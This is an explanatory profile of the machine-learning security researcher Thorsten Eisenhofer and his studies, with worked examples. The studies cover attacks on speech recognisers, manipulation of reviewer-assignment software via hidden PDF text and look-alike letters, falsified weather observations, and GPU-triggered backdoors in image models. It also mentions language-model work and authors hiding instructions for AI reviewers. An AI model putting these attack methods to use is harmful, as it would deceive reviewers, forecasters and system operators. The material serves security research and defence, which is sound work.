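# Thorsten Eisenhofer: career and research in machine-learning security

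## Education, positions and collaborators

Thorsten Eisenhofer is a German computer scientist who studies attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. He is a tenure-track faculty member at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, where he heads a research group. He received his doctorate from Ruhr University Bochum in 2023 and then worked as a postdoctoral researcher in Berlin. According to his CISPA profile, his research often extends beyond the model to the system around it, including the hardware that performs the computations.

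A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. Software companies build such models into larger products. An email program may use one to filter spam, for example, and an antivirus program may use one to detect harmful files. A machine-learning system consists of the model and the software, data processing and hardware around it. Specialists in adversarial machine learning mostly study how to fool the model, while specialists in systems security study how to attack and protect whole computer systems. Eisenhofer trained in systems security and applied its approach to the study of models. In much of his work, he argues that nobody can judge how secure a model is without looking at the system that contains it.

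### The doctorate at Bochum

At Bochum, Eisenhofer belonged to CASA (Cyber Security in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries), a German Cluster of Excellence, which is a large university research programme with public funding for a fixed term. CASA groups its researchers into hubs, and his entry in its directory, *Thorsten Eisenhofer*, places him in Hub C, Secure Systems.

Thorsten Holz, a systems security specialist who co-wrote most of Eisenhofer's early papers, was the senior researcher closest to his doctoral work. Holz worked at Bochum from 2010 to 2021 and is now a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, according to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Dr. Thorsten Holz*. He was one of CASA's three spokespersons from 2019 to 2021. Holz moved to CISPA in October 2021, twenty months before Eisenhofer's examination, but Eisenhofer still took his degree at Bochum.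 Holz kept his tie to the cluster after the move, and CASA's *Thorsten Holz* lists his institution as both CISPA and CASA.

In his thesis, *Security of machine learning systems* (2023), he treats the model as one part of a larger system and examines what opportunities this gives an attacker. He took the oral examination on 19 June 2023, and the university library published the thesis online on 19 October. Before the examination, Eisenhofer had already written with all three referees: Holz (since 2020), Nicolas Papernot (two preprints in 2022) and Konrad Rieck (a preprint in March 2023). Less than three months after the examination, he was working in Rieck's group.

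### Berlin, then Saarbrücken

Konrad Rieck's Machine Learning and Security group (MLSec) announced Eisenhofer's arrival as a postdoc on 1 September 2023 in its *News and Updates*. The group is part of the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), TU Berlin's research institute for machine learning and data management. Rieck had moved to Berlin in January 2023 after leading the Institute of System Security at TU Braunschweig, according to BIFOLD's page *Prof. Dr. Konrad Rieck*. He became one of BIFOLD's deputy directors in April 2026. His researchers build attacks to find weak points in models, training procedures and the software that runs models, and they design defences based on what they find.

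Before he joined the group, Eisenhofer presented a joint paper with it at the USENIX Security Symposium in California on 9 August 2023. The paper was about how to manipulate the software that assigns scientific papers to reviewers. In April 2025 he presented a paper in Copenhagen on verifiable machine unlearning, which uses cryptographic proofs to let people check that an operator has removed their data from a model. That October the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) gave a Distinguished Paper Award to a study of how an attacker could manipulate AI weather forecasts. Erik Imgrund, Rieck's doctoral student, wrote the study with Eisenhofer and Rieck.

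Eisenhofer most likely moved from BIFOLD to CISPA in Saarbrücken in the winter of 2025–26. BIFOLD's notice of the award, dated 16 October 2025, still listed him among its researchers. CISPA's *General PhD Call*, which invited applications up to 15 January 2026, introduced him as new faculty, though he may not have started by then. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the end of that January, gives CISPA as his only affiliation and Berlin affiliations for his three co-authors.

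CISPA is a national research centre for information security and trustworthy artificial intelligence. It belongs to the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest network of national research centres. Its researchers work in six areas, from the mathematics of cryptography to the security of hardware, and CISPA cites a first place in computer security in CSRankings, which is based on publications. According to its spring 2025 recruitment notice, *Tenure-Track Faculty in all areas related to Information Security and Artificial Intelligence*, a tenure-track post there lasts five years and leads towards the equivalent of an endowed full professorship.

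Eisenhofer's group describes two interests in the doctoral call. One is attacks on learned models, including attacks through the steps before and after the model and through the hardware and software it runs on. The other is using models, including language models, for security work such as finding vulnerabilities and classifying malware. Moritz Schlögel, another new faculty member in the same call, had already written two papers with him.

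### Collaborators and publications

dblp's *Thorsten Eisenhofer*, his page in an online bibliography of computer science, held 23 separate papers at the end of February 2026, if one counts a preprint and its published version as one and leaves out the thesis. They divide almost cleanly by collaborator. Lea Schönherr co-wrote twelve of them and Rieck eight, and no paper carries both names. Of the other three, Eisenhofer wrote two with Papernot and one with a group of cryptographers.

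The partnership with Schönherr is the larger and older one. It began in 2020 and first focused mainly on speech recognition. *Imperio* (2020) deals with manipulated sounds that cause speech recognition errors even when played through a loudspeaker in a room. *Dompteur* (2021) presents a defence against manipulated audio, and *Venomave* (2023) deals with tampering with the recordings used to train a speech recogniser. Holz and Dorothea Kolossa co-wrote all three, as well as a study of what accidentally triggers smart speakers. From 2024, Schönherr and Eisenhofer turned to large language models. They wrote about how an operator can disguise the instructions it gives a model, whether systems built around language models leak confidential information, and how well such models can interpret deliberately scrambled program code. Holz co-wrote eight of the twelve papers.

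Eisenhofer's papers with Rieck are more often about the systems around a model, or about software that contains no model. Rieck's doctoral students are first authors of seven of the eight papers: Jonas Möller and Felix Weissberg of three each, and Erik Imgrund of one. The papers' topics include virtual backgrounds in video calls, weather forecasting, and the numerical libraries and graphics processors on which models run. In BIFOLD's *Jonas Möller*, Möller describes his research as the study of how differences in the implementation of machine-learning components affect the security of the entire system, which is very close to Eisenhofer's programme. The collaboration has continued since Eisenhofer changed posts. BIFOLD's *Erik Imgrund* lists two more joint papers from 2026, one in June on language models that disguise malicious code as harmless-looking text, and one in November on printed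 patterns for taking control of autonomous vehicles.

Papernot co-authored two papers with Eisenhofer, one on verifiable unlearning and one on databases that use learned models internally. Both appeared as preprints in 2022 and were published in 2025. Doreen Riepel, a cryptographer, co-authored three of his papers on largely unrelated topics: his one paper in pure cryptography, the paper on reviewer assignment, and the paper on unlearning, whose proofs of deletion require cryptography.

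The groups of collaborators around Schönherr and Rieck overlap in one paper, *Chasing Shadows*, a critique of research methods in language-model security that appeared as a preprint in December 2025. It has fifteen authors, including Eisenhofer, Schönherr, Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and Christian Wressnegger. MLSec's *Research Team* page lists the last three as past members of Rieck's group.

Eisenhofer has also worked on topics beyond machine-learning security. In 2020 he was second author of a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on recognising deepfakes, images generated by a model, through frequency analysis, which separates a picture into coarse and fine patterns. A related study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024 tested how well people in several countries can tell generated media from real media. At the Network and Distributed System Security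 Symposium (NDSS) in 2023, he and eight others examined DroneID, an identification signal sent by drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. His cryptography paper, at CRYPTO 2022, concerns password-authenticated key exchange, which lets two parties who share only a password agree on a strong secret key. He has also worked on fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until it fails. Long author lists, such as the drone paper's, show whom he worked with more clearly than how much he contributed. He is first author of three papers: *Dompteur*, the reviewer-assignment attack and the unlearning paper. He is listed last on the 2024 preprint about secrets in language-model systems, a position the field usually gives to the senior researcher.

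### Threat models, adversarial examples and the two spaces

Research on attacks starts from a threat model, which states the assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. The goals are mostly the same as elsewhere in computer security, such as accessing private information, manipulating data or decisions, or taking a system down. When a system has a learned component, defenders must also protect the data and the model, according to the textbook chapter *Security and Privacy*. An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from all of its parameters to only its outputs.

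The threat model of Möller and colleagues rests on specific assumptions. The victim runs the same model on different hardware, perhaps small devices during development and powerful ones in production. The attacker knows this and can alter the model before the victim installs it, for instance by uploading a modified copy to a public platform. The attacker wants chosen inputs to produce wrong outputs only on the production machines, so that engineers who check those inputs on a development machine notice nothing wrong. On all other inputs, the model should behave as before. If one assumption doesn't hold, the threat may disappear. For example, a company that trains its own model and guards it well has little to fear from this particular attacker.

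An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. What an attacker can alter depends on where in the system the alteration happens. A malware filter, for example, receives programs, but its model cannot work on them directly, so another component first turns each program file into a list of numbers, called features. The real objects that a system receives, here the program files, form the problem space, and the lists of numbers form the feature space. If z is a program, φ(z) its list of features and f the model, then the filter's output is f(φ(z)).

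Suppose the filter uses two features: a, the number of system functions for encrypting files that a program calls, and b, the number of ordinary English phrases stored in the program's file. The filter computes the score 2a − 0.5b and blocks any program that scores above 5. A piece of ransomware, which locks its victim's files and demands money for the key, has a = 6 and b = 4, so it scores 10 and the filter blocks it.

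An attacker who works in feature space can lower a from 6 to 3, which drops the score to 4, so the attack succeeds on paper. But the ransomware needs all six functions to do its damage, and no working version of it has the features a = 3 and b = 4.

An attack in problem space has to change the file itself and keep the ransomware working. The attacker could add twelve phrases that the program never uses. Now b is 16 and the score is again 4, but this time a real file passes the filter and still locks the victim's data. In symbols, the attacker needs a second program z′ that does the same harm as z and for which f(φ(z′)) is "harmless". This is usually the harder task, because one change to a file can affect several features at once (twelve more phrases also make the file longer, which a better filter might count against it), and there is generally no formula for turning a desired list of numbers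 back into a program.

In *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself*, an interview that Theobald (2026) wrote up for CISPA, Eisenhofer said, "In the real world, malware is a program—not a feature vector." He objected that many papers assume the attacker has full control of the numbers that enter the model, which attackers on real systems rarely have.

The gap is easy to overlook with images because pixel values are very nearly the numbers that the model receives. But most systems first shrink a picture to a fixed size, and Rieck and his colleagues showed in 2020 that this step can be attacked. According to BIFOLD's description of the work, an attacker can alter a picture so that a person notices nothing, yet its content changes when the system scales it down. The model then classifies the scaled-down picture, which no person has seen.

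## Doctoral research at Bochum: protecting systems that contain a learned model

In his thesis, Eisenhofer argues that researchers had learned a great deal about attacks on models, but had used threat models too simple to capture what practical attackers know, can do and want. Once a company builds a model into a product, other software processes the input before the model receives it. This makes attacks harder, but the software also has weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. He therefore argues for studying the whole system. He still held this view in 2026, when he told Theobald that attackers in practice rarely target the model directly.

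He applied the approach in three studies that he began as a doctoral student. The attacker differs in each: someone who tampers with a recording, an author who submits a paper to a conference, and the company that runs the model.

### Making attacks on speech recognition audible

An attacker can add noise to a recording so that a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, transcribes a different sentence. A person hears "Play the Beatles", for example, while the recogniser transcribes "Unlock the front door". The most advanced attacks of the time put the noise in parts of the sound that people cannot hear. Researchers had proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and others had broken them. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accepted that some attacks would succeed and tried to make the noise audible to people.

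People cannot hear a sound below a certain loudness, and this threshold depends on the sound's pitch. A loud tone also drowns out quieter tones of similar pitch, including some that come shortly after it. The MPEG-1 audio standard contains a mathematical model of these effects, which Dompteur uses to decide what to throw away. It cuts a recording into short slices and splits each slice into frequencies. If S(n,k) is the strength of frequency k in slice n and H(n,k) is the hearing threshold at that point, Dompteur deletes the component whenever

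S(n,k) ≤ H(n,k) + Φ.

The margin Φ, in decibels, sets how strict the filter is. At Φ = 0 it removes only sounds a person could not hear, and at higher values it also removes quiet audible sounds. A second filter removes everything below 200 hertz and above 7,000 hertz, where speech carries little information.

Eisenhofer and colleagues then used Kaldi, a popular open-source speech recognition toolkit, to train a recogniser from scratch on the filtered sound. They measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words per hundred words spoken. When they fed filtered sound to an ordinary Kaldi recogniser, its error rate rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, so it had been relying partly on sound that people cannot hear. The retrained recogniser had learned to do without that sound, with an error rate of 6.10% on filtered sound and 6.33% on unfiltered sound.

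No filter of this kind can stop every attack. An attacker who can change a recording without limit can replace it with a spoken command, and a recogniser that ignored spoken commands would be useless. Dompteur limits where the attacker can put noise, but not how much they can add. To test it, Eisenhofer and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew every detail of the model and the filters and had adapted the attack to them. They took 50 recordings of about five seconds each and tried to make the recogniser transcribe every one as "send secret financial report".

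| Recogniser | Successful attacks (of 50) | Average strength of speech relative to noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, noise hidden from human hearing | 37 | 8.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.36 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.71 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.62 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | – |

A negative number means that the noise had more energy than the speech. The paper's main result is that Dompteur forced the attacker to add 24.33 decibels more noise on average. That is the gap between the hidden attacks on Kaldi and the attacks at Φ = 12, where the average covers only the two recordings on which the attack worked. The steady trend from one setting to the next is better evidence. Stricter filtering also makes the recogniser less accurate. At Φ = 14, the error rate on ordinary speech was 7.83%, about two more mistakes per hundred words than Kaldi made without any filter.

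In the listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of clean recordings, deliberately spoiled ones, and attacks on both recognisers. They could easily tell the attacks on Dompteur from the clean recordings and from the attacks on Kaldi. Differences between the versions accounted for about 77% of the variation in the ratings. However, the participants had a clean recording for comparison and knew they were judging quality. Somebody at home has no clean copy and may blame the noise on a bad loudspeaker. The defence also depends on a person listening, so an attack on a voice assistant in an empty room will go unnoticed. Eisenhofer and colleagues also named the unmet goal of forcing changes so large that a listener would hear the hidden command itself.

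### Choosing the reviewers of one's own paper

Scientific conferences ask several experts to review each submitted paper. The largest machine-learning conferences receive more than 10,000 papers and have more than 7,000 reviewers, so they use software to assign papers to reviewers. In *No more Reviewer #2*, Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues (2023) showed that authors can alter a paper to make the software select or avoid particular reviewers. A dishonest author might want a friend, or somebody who doesn't know the subject well and will overlook mistakes.

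The most common matching program at the time was the Toronto Paper Matching System. Its code is not public, so the team attacked Autobid, an open-source program that works the same way. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, had used Autobid in 2017 and 2018.

Autobid first extracts the text from a paper's PDF. It drops common words such as "the", reduces the rest to their stems ("attacker" and "attackable" both become "attack"), and counts how often each stem occurs. A topic model then turns these counts into a mixture of topics. Each topic is a set of probabilities for words. In a topic about malware, "virus" would have a high probability and "theorem" a low one. The model learns the topics from the reviewers' own publications by finding words that tend to occur together.

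Autobid computes a topic mixture for each reviewer from that person's past papers. If x stands for the word counts of a submission, A_r for those of reviewer r's papers, and Γ for the step from counts to topics, the matching score is

b = Γ(A_r) · Γ(x).

The dot means the program multiplies the two shares of each topic and adds up the results. Suppose the topics are cryptography, malware and networks, and a paper has the mixture (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). A malware specialist with the mixture (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.73, and a cryptographer with (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.24. If the author shifts the paper's mixture to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the malware specialist drops to 0.28 and the cryptographer rises to 0.49. The program then assigns papers to maximize the total score, within limits on each reviewer's workload.

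Shifting the mixture is hard for two reasons, even for an author who could set the word counts freely. First, there is no simple formula for which words to change, and a topic model gives each word little weight, so the attack needs many changes. Second, words that match a paper to one cryptographer also match it to all the others. The attack therefore looks for words that are typical of the target reviewer but not of the reviewers ranked nearby. It tries many combinations, keeps the most promising and builds on them.

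The author must also turn the new word counts into a paper that people can read. Eisenhofer and colleagues used several kinds of edit:

- **Visible text.** The author adds references to real papers, swaps words for synonyms, makes common spelling mistakes such as "appearence", or inserts sentences written by a language model.
- **Look-alike letters.** The author replaces a letter with a nearly identical one from another alphabet, so that the software no longer recognises the word.
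- **Hidden text.** PDF files can carry an alternative text for people who use screen readers. The matching software extracts this text, while a reviewer sees only the original word.

An author can claim that a spelling mistake was accidental, but can't plausibly say the same of hidden text. As with the malware file, edits also have side effects. Adding a reference for one useful word also adds the cited authors' names and the rest of the title.

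The attack handles these side effects by alternating between feature space and problem space. It works out which word counts would give the desired ranking and edits the paper to get as close as it can. Then it recounts the words and continues the search from the new counts. It also records which words it could not change, for example because hidden text does not work in a caption, and avoids them in the next round. With all kinds of edit allowed, a single pass succeeded in 77% of cases, and several rounds raised this to 100%.

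In the main experiment, Eisenhofer and colleagues simulated the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, using its real committee of 165 reviewers and 32 of its accepted papers. Each paper received five reviewers. The attacker tried to add a reviewer ranked sixth to tenth for the paper, remove one of the top five, or do both.

An attacker who fully knew the matching system and could use hidden text succeeded in 99.7% of cases, typically within seven minutes. Adding a reviewer typically took 704 word changes and removing one took 1,032, in papers averaging 7,649 words. Attempts to choose all five reviewers succeeded 65% of the time. Visible edits alone were much less effective. On a set of easier targets, they succeeded in 41% of cases when the team kept them to an inconspicuous number, and in 67% when it allowed four times as many.

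A more realistic attacker knows who is on the committee but has no access to the matching system or its training data. This attacker can download the reviewers' papers and train a substitute model. Topic models vary a lot between training runs, so an attack on one copy often fails on another. Eisenhofer and colleagues solved this by attacking up to eight substitutes at once. The attacker could then bring in a reviewer in up to 90% of cases and remove one in up to 81%. Whether the substitutes had been trained on the same papers as the real system made little difference. But with eight substitutes, the typical number of changes rose to 7,556, about as many words as a whole paper, and the team made these changes with hidden text. The high success rates for partial knowledge therefore show little about how well the attack would work for an author who edits only the visible text.

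To find out whether people would notice visible changes, the team asked 21 security researchers to write a short review of one paper each. Twelve received a manipulated paper and nine an original. The team asked them only afterwards whether they thought somebody had manipulated the paper. One of the twelve suspected manipulation, for reasons unrelated to the attack, and two of the nine wrongly suspected it in an original. The test was small, and seven of the participants had never reviewed a paper.

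As a defence, Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest having the software read the page as a person does. They replaced the text extraction with optical character recognition, which identifies letters from an image of the page. Hidden text and look-alike letters then no longer worked at all, but visible edits worked as well as before. The new step took 56 seconds per paper instead of 0.14. Conferences can also flag unusual fonts and check references against a database. The team informed the developers of both matching programs. When BIFOLD announced the work, it said that nobody could yet solve the underlying problem of automatically falsified text.

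### Later attacks on matching and on AI reviewers

By 2024, many machine-learning conferences were using a neural network called SPECTER instead of a topic model. SPECTER turns a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which the conference compares with the numbers for each reviewer's past papers. Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah (2024), in *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions*, studied what happens when an author and a reviewer collude. The reviewer deletes every paper from their profile except the one most similar to the author's submission. The author then adds to the submission's abstract a sentence about that paper's subject and up to ten of its keywords. In one example, a submission about models that handle text and images gained a sentence about robots searching for objects, and the reviewer's rank for that submission rose from 101st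 to first.

Hsieh and colleagues tested this on data from NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference with 7,900 reviewers. An automated version of the attack moved a reviewer from 101st place into the top five in 93% of 300 trials. It succeeded in 67% of 100 trials when the reviewer started in 1,001st place. The attack needed no hidden text and no knowledge of that year's committee, which the 2023 attack had assumed.

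These results are consistent with what Eisenhofer and colleagues had pointed out, that topic models resist small changes better than neural networks do. But they don't isolate the effect of the model type, because SPECTER uses only the title and abstract, so a few words have more influence, and because the reviewer was helping. Trimming the profile alone put the reviewer in the top five in 41% of trials.

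Hsieh and colleagues also ran a larger detection test, with 58 researchers and 116 short reviews. The participants said the abstract did not match the paper in 24% of reviews of manipulated papers, compared with 6% for papers whose abstracts a language model had only paraphrased. None of them suspected manipulation. Hsieh and colleagues recommend that conferences require longer reviewer profiles, average the similarity over all of a reviewer's papers, and add some randomness to the assignment. The conference platform they notified has since introduced safeguards, which a major conference has used.

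Some conferences have also begun to use language models to write reviews, which gives authors another system to manipulate. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, cite the reviewer-assignment attack as an early case of manipulating software that processes papers. They had a language model rewrite 60 papers, using an AI-written review of each but no new experiments. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. Most conferences forbid authors to hide instructions for an AI reviewer in a paper, but these rewrites broke no conference rule and cost about 25 cents each.

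The gain is modest, and some of it may reflect clearer writing, although Baumann and colleagues report that most of the changes were stylistic, such as more words like "robust", and that most of the more substantial additions were interpretations the results did not support. They are also concerned about scale. An author who learns to please one human reviewer has no similar advantage with the next, but the same rewriting method raised scores from several models, and AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did.

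### Proving that a company has deleted data

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company delete their data. If the company has already trained a model on the data, deleting the file may not be enough, because models can memorise parts of their training data. The most thorough method of machine unlearning is to retrain the model without the deleted records, which takes a lot of computation. Amnesiac unlearning needs less, because it subtracts the changes that a record directly caused during training. Some of the record's influence remains, because it also affected later changes.

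A company might only pretend to remove a user's data from its model, to save money or to keep the model accurate. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) asked how users could check. Inspecting the model does not help, because earlier research had shown that training with and without a given record can produce exactly the same model. They therefore require the company to prove what procedure it carried out. Eisenhofer did this work during an internship at the Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research.

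The company updates its model in rounds, and in each round it either adds records or deletes some. Let D_i be the training data after round i, and U_i the list of all records deleted so far. In every round, the company must prove that:

- it produced the new model from the old one with the training or unlearning procedure that everybody had agreed on;
- no record is in both D_i and U_i;
- U_i still contains everything that was in U_{i−1}.

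A deleted record can never leave the list of deleted records, and nothing on that list may be in the training data. The company therefore cannot delete a record, show its owner the proof, and put the record back a week later. A single proof at the time of deletion would not prevent this.

The proofs use two cryptographic tools, a hash function and a SNARK. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short code, and finding two sets of data with the same code is practically impossible. After each round the company sends its users such codes for the model and the training data, so it cannot later claim to have used other data. A SNARK is a short proof that somebody carried out a computation correctly. Users can check it much faster than they could repeat the computation, and they don't need a copy of the training data. Anyone who asked for a deletion also receives a separate proof that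 their record is not in the data behind the latest code.

Eisenhofer and colleagues define security through a game. A cheating company wins if it proves in one round that it deleted a record, adds the record back to the training data in a later round, and all its proofs still pass. A system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

The company has to prove all of its training as well as its deletions. Eisenhofer and colleagues report that proving a deletion adds only a small overhead to proving the training, which varies with the unlearning method. They tested the system on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, using tasks with two possible answers. These models are tiny compared with a modern language model, so the experiments do not show that the approach is practical at that size. Users also have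 to check the proofs of every round, even when they have not requested a deletion, unless they trust an auditor to do it.

A company could still cheat by inventing a new user and re-adding the deleted data under that name. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem open, because a real new user might have the same data. The proofs also do not show that the company answers its customers with the updated model instead of an old copy. If the agreed method is an approximate one such as amnesiac unlearning, the proof shows only that the company ran it, and the record may still influence the model. And because the proofs cover only the training data, the company could keep the record in another database.

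## Work with the Berlin group: attacks through data, software and hardware

At Bochum, Eisenhofer had mostly studied attackers who supply the input themselves, such as a recording or a PDF. With Rieck's group in Berlin, he turned to parts of the system further from the model: the measurements that other software turns into the input, and the libraries and processors that do the model's arithmetic.

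### False measurements in a weather forecast

Weather services have traditionally simulated the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Models that learn from past weather have begun to beat these simulations, and they run in less than ten minutes on a single computer. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked Google's GenCast, the most accurate of these learned models at the time.

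GenCast represents the weather as values such as temperature, wind and pressure at each point of a grid around the globe. In the study, the grid had 65,160 points and more than five million values. The model predicts the next state of the grid from the last two, which are twelve hours apart, and then uses that prediction to predict the state after it. Each prediction starts as random noise, which the model refines in 40 steps. Forecasters run it several times and compare the results to see how uncertain a forecast is.

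Instruments rarely sit exactly at the grid points. Other software therefore combines readings from ground stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites into one estimate per point, a step that meteorologists call data assimilation. The software starts from an earlier short-range forecast and corrects it towards the new readings, allowing for the usual size of the errors in each. Satellites from many countries supply about 90% of the data. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 satellites from US agencies, 14 from European agencies and 3 from Chinese agencies.

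The attacker in the study controls a single satellite in polar orbit. The attacker could be a saboteur, somebody who has broken into a ground station, or the government that runs the satellite. The satellite passes over every point on Earth about twice a day, so the attacker can influence the whole grid, but only a little at each point. The attacker also knows the model in full, which is realistic because developers publish most of the leading weather models.

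With around 100 satellites in use, one satellite accounts for about 1% of the observation error on average. Imgrund and colleagues set a stricter limit, allowing the attacker's changes to raise the noise in the grid by at most 0.25% relative to the usual error of a short-range forecast. The changes also had to average out to zero for each kind of measurement. The attack spreads tiny changes over the entire grid. In their abstract, they describe it as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but that figure is the rise in noise.

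They picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 largest population centres, with random dates in 2022, and tried to make GenCast predict extreme weather there two days ahead. A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the seasonal average by more than a 99th-percentile threshold.

| Forecast | Rise in noise needed for an extreme forecast | Average change at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
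| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 metres per second |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm |

The added wind alone matches the peak winds of a weak hurricane. Two existing attacks on similar models did much worse, and only one of them produced an extreme forecast within the limit, for temperature.

The attack could also hide real disasters. For Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the altered forecast showed the storm releasing its rain over the sea before it reached land. For Hurricane Katrina, the predicted track moved away from New Orleans. The altered forecast for the European heat wave of 2006 was less convincing because it showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a meteorologist would probably question. Imgrund and colleagues think an attacker could avoid this by aiming for a specific temperature instead of the lowest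 possible one.

They also tested whether a defender could detect the changes. Even under theoretically ideal conditions, the detection rate stayed below 3.1%. They therefore recommend that weather services delay the large-scale use of learned models unless the services can fully trust their data sources.

However, the experiments changed the grid after data assimilation, not the satellite readings. A real attacker would have to send readings that produce the right pattern after the software combines them with everyone else's. The 0.25% limit restricts the size of the changes but does not show that someone with one satellite could produce that pattern. As with the malware filter, the study demonstrates an attack in feature space but not yet in problem space.

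### One model, different answers

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. So (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 and 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) give different results on the machine, although they are mathematically equal.

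The 32-bit floating-point format, which is common in machine learning, keeps about seven digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues illustrate the effect with a table of 100 rows and 100 columns in which every entry is 0.01. Squaring each entry and adding up the 10,000 results should give exactly 1:

10,000 × 0.01² = 1.

An Nvidia A100 graphics processor (GPU) returned 0.99999994, while the newer H100 returned 0.99999905. The results differ because the chips split the work into different groups and so add the numbers in a different order, not because either chip is faulty.

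Such differences rarely change the output of an image classifier, which computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. That score usually exceeds the others by far more than any rounding error. But near a decision boundary, where two labels tie, rounding can change the output. Suppose a picture's score for "cat" is 0.0000003 higher than its score for "dog" on the first processor. If rounding on the second processor shifts the gap by 0.0000005 in favor of "dog", the classifier outputs "dog" instead. The model's output F(x; h) therefore depends on the processor h as well as on the picture x, and for some pictures F(x; h₁) ≠ F(x; h₂).

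Shanmugavelu and five co-authors (2025) showed that a model can misclassify an unchanged input even without an attacker, because a GPU may run many additions at once in no fixed order. Inputs near a decision boundary are especially vulnerable. They also found that standard tests may overestimate a model's robustness to adversarial examples by up to 4.6%.

Programmers rarely write the additions themselves. Frameworks such as PyTorch pass them to a numerical library tuned for certain processors. A common standard, BLAS, defines what each operation should compute but not the order of the steps. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could craft images that the same model labels differently depending on the library. They compared six libraries: OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL and Apple Accelerate on CPUs, and Nvidia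 cuBLAS on a GPU.

The attacker knows the model and the libraries, but the task is still hard because pixel brightness in an image file is a whole number. The attacker therefore cannot move a picture towards a boundary in arbitrarily small steps, and has to find a valid picture in the narrow gap where the libraries disagree. The team tried 1,024 pictures for each pair of libraries, or 128 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

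| Pictures | Success with two CPU libraries | Success with Nvidia's library and a CPU library |
|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet | 27–44% | 100% |

The team traced the high rates for Nvidia's library to convolution, an operation that slides small filters across a picture and needs many additions. In PyTorch, all the CPU libraries appear to share the same convolution code, so they differ only in other parts of the model, while Nvidia's library has its own. The results for clothing fit this explanation, because that model contains no convolutions and Nvidia's library hardly stands out. Four of the libraries ran on the same Intel processor, so only the library can explain their disagreements. Apple's and Nvidia's libraries need their own hardware, so comparisons with them mix the effects of library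 and chip.

BIFOLD's *Even the smallest number can make a big difference* points out that an attacker could use such a picture to cover their tracks. An investigator who runs the same file through the same model on a different machine may see a harmless result. Rieck said there that his team had known about the small differences between libraries but was amazed at how precisely an attacker could control them.

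Training the model on adversarial examples, a standard defence, did not protect it well enough. The team's own defence adds a tiny amount of noise to each picture before the model receives it. It computes the noise from the picture and a secret key, so the same picture always gets the same noise and the model's answers stay reproducible. Without the key, an attacker cannot predict where the noise will move the picture, and the noise is larger than the gap they need to hit.

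The test assumed an attacker who knew everything except the key. For Nvidia's library on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell from 95.26% to zero. The highest remaining rate in any setting was 0.69%, and the models lost no accuracy. The libraries still classify some pictures differently, so the protection works only while the key stays secret.

### Backdoors that depend on the processor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, usually a mark in the input such as a small symbol in the corner of a picture. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, the condition is the type of GPU the model runs on. The altered model mislabels a chosen, ordinary picture on one type of GPU but not on another.

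The attack has two parts. The attacker first moves the decision boundary right beside the chosen picture, while keeping the rest of the model almost unchanged. Slight further changes then make the rounding errors of the two processors push the picture to opposite sides of the boundary. On one model, the first part alone worked in 56% of runs, presumably because being so close to the boundary is often enough, and both parts together worked in 96%.

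Möller and colleagues tested five Nvidia GPU setups: an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and a second A100 split by software into smaller virtual GPUs. They used three image models, ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer, all trained on ImageNet. For each pair of setups, they ran the attack 100 times, using a fresh copy of the model and a new random picture for each run.

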